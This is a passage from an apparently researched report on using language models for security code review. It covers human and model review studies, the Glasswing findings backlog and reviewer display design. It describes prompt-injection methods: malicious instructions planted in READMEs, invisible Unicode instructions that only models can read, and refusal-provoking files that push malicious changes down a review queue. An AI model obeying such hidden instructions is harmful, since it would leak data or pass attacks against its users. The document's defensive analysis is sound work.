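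Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automatic review only after the human reviewer has submitted their own. Developers may not welcome this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, where developers generally preferred to have the model's review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. A company could provide the model's review at the start for routine changes and require an independent human judgement first for risky ones.

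Other workplace evidence on time is also mixed. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025) describes a trial in which nine expert developers used a review tool for 15 days. Four said it saved them time. When asked what was wrong with the tool's poorer reviews, four said the reviews sometimes just explained the code, three said they focused on irrelevant parts, and two said they contained factual errors. These are opinions, and the trial did not measure how many flaws the developers missed.

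*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked people's eyes as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. Some participants saw comments labelling certain passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, while others saw the same passages unlabelled. The result, as in the title, was the same scrutiny and more time, which suggests that reviewers don't approve code just because they think an AI system wrote it. It doesn't show whether they would trust a scanner's verdict. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) sets out a trial closer to security work, in which developers will repair vulnerabilities with or without a model. The researchers expect repairs made with the model to be faster but less secure.

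### Malicious instructions in documentation

People can also miss adversarial text that is in front of them. Kao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *You Told Me to Do It*, built ReadSecBench, a set of 500 README files to which they added malicious instructions, such as to upload a private file. They used it mainly to test agents, but also gave three files each to 15 people at a European university, aged 23 to 30, who studied computer science, electrical engineering, management information systems or robotics.

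The researchers asked participants to mark any sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing. In 45 reviews, nobody identified a planted instruction. Participants made no relevant comment in 24 reviews (53.3%), complained only about the language in 18 (40%), and felt vaguely uneasy about the content in three.

Kao and colleagues deliberately didn't mention security, because they wanted to know what people notice in ordinary reading. Their result is therefore weak evidence about a security reviewer who is looking for an attack, and the study had no comparison group with that task. The sample was also small, at 15 people. If one person in six would normally notice the instructions, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the 15 did.

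The planted instructions also looked like ordinary setup steps, so the result applies more to routine-looking text, such as a misleading pull-request description, than to the weapons texts of June 2026.

### Text that people and models see differently

Sometimes a reviewer can't notice the adversarial text. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes invisible characters that control text direction for scripts such as Arabic and Hebrew. *Trojan Source* (Boucher and Anderson, made public in 2021) showed that an attacker can use these characters to make code appear on screen in a different order from the one the compiler follows. For example, what looks like a working security check may be part of a comment.

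A model normally receives the characters in the same order as the compiler, so it may catch a trick that a person cannot see. But attackers can also use other invisible characters to write instructions that only a model can read. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested five models on such instructions. How often a model followed them depended on its provider and on the encoding, and models that could use tools followed them far more often.

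Many compilers, editors and code-hosting sites added defences before the 2021 announcement. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source*, a blog post about the discovery, credits a 99-day embargo that gave them time. The discoverers' website, *Some Vulnerabilities are Invisible* (2023), recommends that editors and websites mark the characters with symbols or warnings, and several now do:

- GitHub has shown a warning on files with text of mixed direction since October 2021, when it published *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021).
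- GitHub (2025) later added a warning for hidden Unicode text in general, which it says can be misinterpreted "especially by AI".
- Visual Studio Code, a popular editor, highlights hidden characters by default.
- Atlassian highlights direction-changing characters in Bitbucket and its other products, and explains the danger when the user points at one.

A warning about hidden characters doesn't help with a visible character that looks like another. James Fuller, a contributor to the data-transfer program curl, demonstrated this with a pull request that replaced one letter of a web address with a letter from a different alphabet. According to curl's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025), no reviewer or automatic check detected the swap. GitHub's comparison of the old and new code showed that something had changed, but the two letters looked identical.

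The project then added a program that checks every file for characters outside a short approved list. This is only one case, but it involved experienced reviewers doing their normal work, so it is more informative for a security team than the README study. The remedy was also simple, because an ordinary program can reliably detect characters that people can't tell apart.

The same problem can arise when people approve an agent's actions. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) warns that someone who approves an agent's request for administrator rights may be approving a different command from the one on the screen.

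### A week's work for reviewers

The following figures are illustrative. A company scans 10,000 changes a week, of which ten are malicious. Its scanner flags 90% of the malicious changes and 1% of the rest:

0.90 × 10 = 9

0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100

Reviewers get about 109 cases a week, of which only nine, or one in twelve, are real. If another 200 scans, all of harmless changes, return no verdict and also go to reviewers, the queue grows to about 309. At half an hour per case, the work rises from about 55 hours a week to 155, or from less than two full-time reviewers to almost four.

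An attacker can create those 200 cases by submitting harmless files that provoke refusals. If the team has time for only 109 cases and picks them at random, it will review about three of the nine malicious changes that the scanner caught. The other six do no harm while the company holds them back. But as the backlog grows, managers may release old cases and reviewers may hurry, which could be the attacker's aim.

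The team could review flagged changes before unanswered ones, and would then reach all nine. But with that fixed order, an attacker could send a malicious file to the back of the queue by making it provoke a refusal. It is safer to rank cases by what the code can do, such as run automatically during installation or read passwords. An ordinary program should work this out from the code, since the attacker may have written the description.

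The team can also group near-identical files, so that reviewers make one decision for 200 copies of the same trick. If the team reviews a few random cases from the bottom of the queue each week, an attacker can't count on a low rank to avoid review.

None of this finds the tenth malicious change, which is among the 9,891 that passed. Reviewing a random sample of 100 of those would take another 50 hours, and the sample would have only about a 1% chance of including it. Even if all 100 were harmless, as many as 3% of the changes that passed, or almost 300, could still be malicious.

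Sampling works better when it concentrates on risky code. Suppose 200 of the passed changes add an installation script or a new outside connection, and a missed malicious change has a 50% chance of being one of them. Reviewers who checked 100 of those 200 would have a 25% chance of finding it. Attackers who learned the criteria would write changes that don't meet them, so part of the sample should stay random.

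The company could instead estimate the scanner's miss rate by adding known malicious test cases, some with adversarial text, to the weekly changes and counting how many the scanner passes. It could measure its reviewers' miss rate the same way. The results would apply only to attacks like the test cases, but the company would not have to find the rare real attacks first. It would have to make sure no test case reached a working product.

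### The backlog in Anthropic's ledger

Large security programmes already produce more findings than people can check. Anthropic uses its models to look for vulnerabilities in open-source software, partly through Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for its open-source findings on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
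|---|---|
| Candidates found by models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of repairs, 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI website, explains the difference. Maintainers have released repairs for 629 findings, but only 217 of these are marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of every finding the company has reported or plans to report.

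*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) divides the ledger's 7,349 entries into 217 fixed flaws, 4,866 reported findings, 193 that Anthropic had not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals. It would therefore be wrong to say that maintainers had fixed only 217 of 7,349 real flaws. As KIberblick points out, VulnCheck also sells vulnerability data, though its figures are accurate.

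VulnCheck considers the pace of repair damning because the "fixed" count rose by only 15 between September and November. The patched count looks less bleak. In May, the security site Openwall (2026) quoted the dashboard as listing 97 patches for 1,596 reports, or 6%, and by November the share had doubled to 12%. But over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the comparison is only approximate.

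The second row of the table is better evidence of limited human capacity than the last. Outside firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic calls this human checking "the rate limiting step". A patch can be missing for other reasons, because repairs take time to write and maintainers sometimes decide that a real flaw isn't worth fixing. Rejecting a malicious change is also much quicker than repairing an old vulnerability.

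In October, Anthropic announced a way around its own bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), which lets projects that join receive reports directly from the model. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes this as an optional fast track for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers get the reports sooner but have to check them themselves.

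At curl, the maintainer Daniel Stenberg had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. Nineteen weren't vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity. Outside firms, by contrast, had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. As Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, the higher figure includes duplicates and real flaws that a maintainer won't fix, so the two figures measure different things. One project's results may also be unusual. Still, a company that buys a scanner should expect its staff to spend much of their time checking findings, even when the scans are cheap.

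### What to show a reviewer

A reviewer needs more than the model's conclusion, especially if adversarial text may have influenced it. A useful display would include these five items:

| Item | What it helps the reviewer judge | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | What the author submitted | Mark invisible and look-alike characters |
| Parsed code | What the program does, without its comments | Link each line to the original |
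| Removed text | Whether someone was trying to influence the scanner | Label it as unverified |
| Rule-based findings | Evidence that comments can't change | List files that the rules don't cover |
| Reason for escalation | Whether the scanner found a flaw, refused or disagreed with itself | Keep a refusal separate from a finding |

The order in which a reviewer sees the material also matters, given how strongly ChatGPT's reviews directed developers' attention. As in a two-pass scan, the reviewer could start with the parsed code and the bare reason for escalation, then record a first opinion before opening the removed text and the model's explanation.

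*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) proposes several of these features, including a comparison of the original text with a cleaned version, a record of what the cleaning removed, and visible marks for invisible characters. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that designers most often use warnings to counter excessive trust in AI systems, but it also describes prompts that make people justify a decision. Reviewers could likewise be required to cite code when they dismiss a finding, as suggested earlier for a scanner's second pass. This would slow down every case, so it suits serious alerts better than a queue of 309 alerts.

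The evidence for such displays is thin. *Unvalidated Trust* proposes a design but doesn't test it on reviewers, and GitHub's announcements of its warnings include no data on whether people act on them. Tufano and colleagues tested giving people a model's findings at the start, but not the alternative order they recommend. A company could use its planted test cases to measure whether the displays help. It would give some reviewers the full display and others only the original code, then compare how many attacks each group catches and how long it takes.
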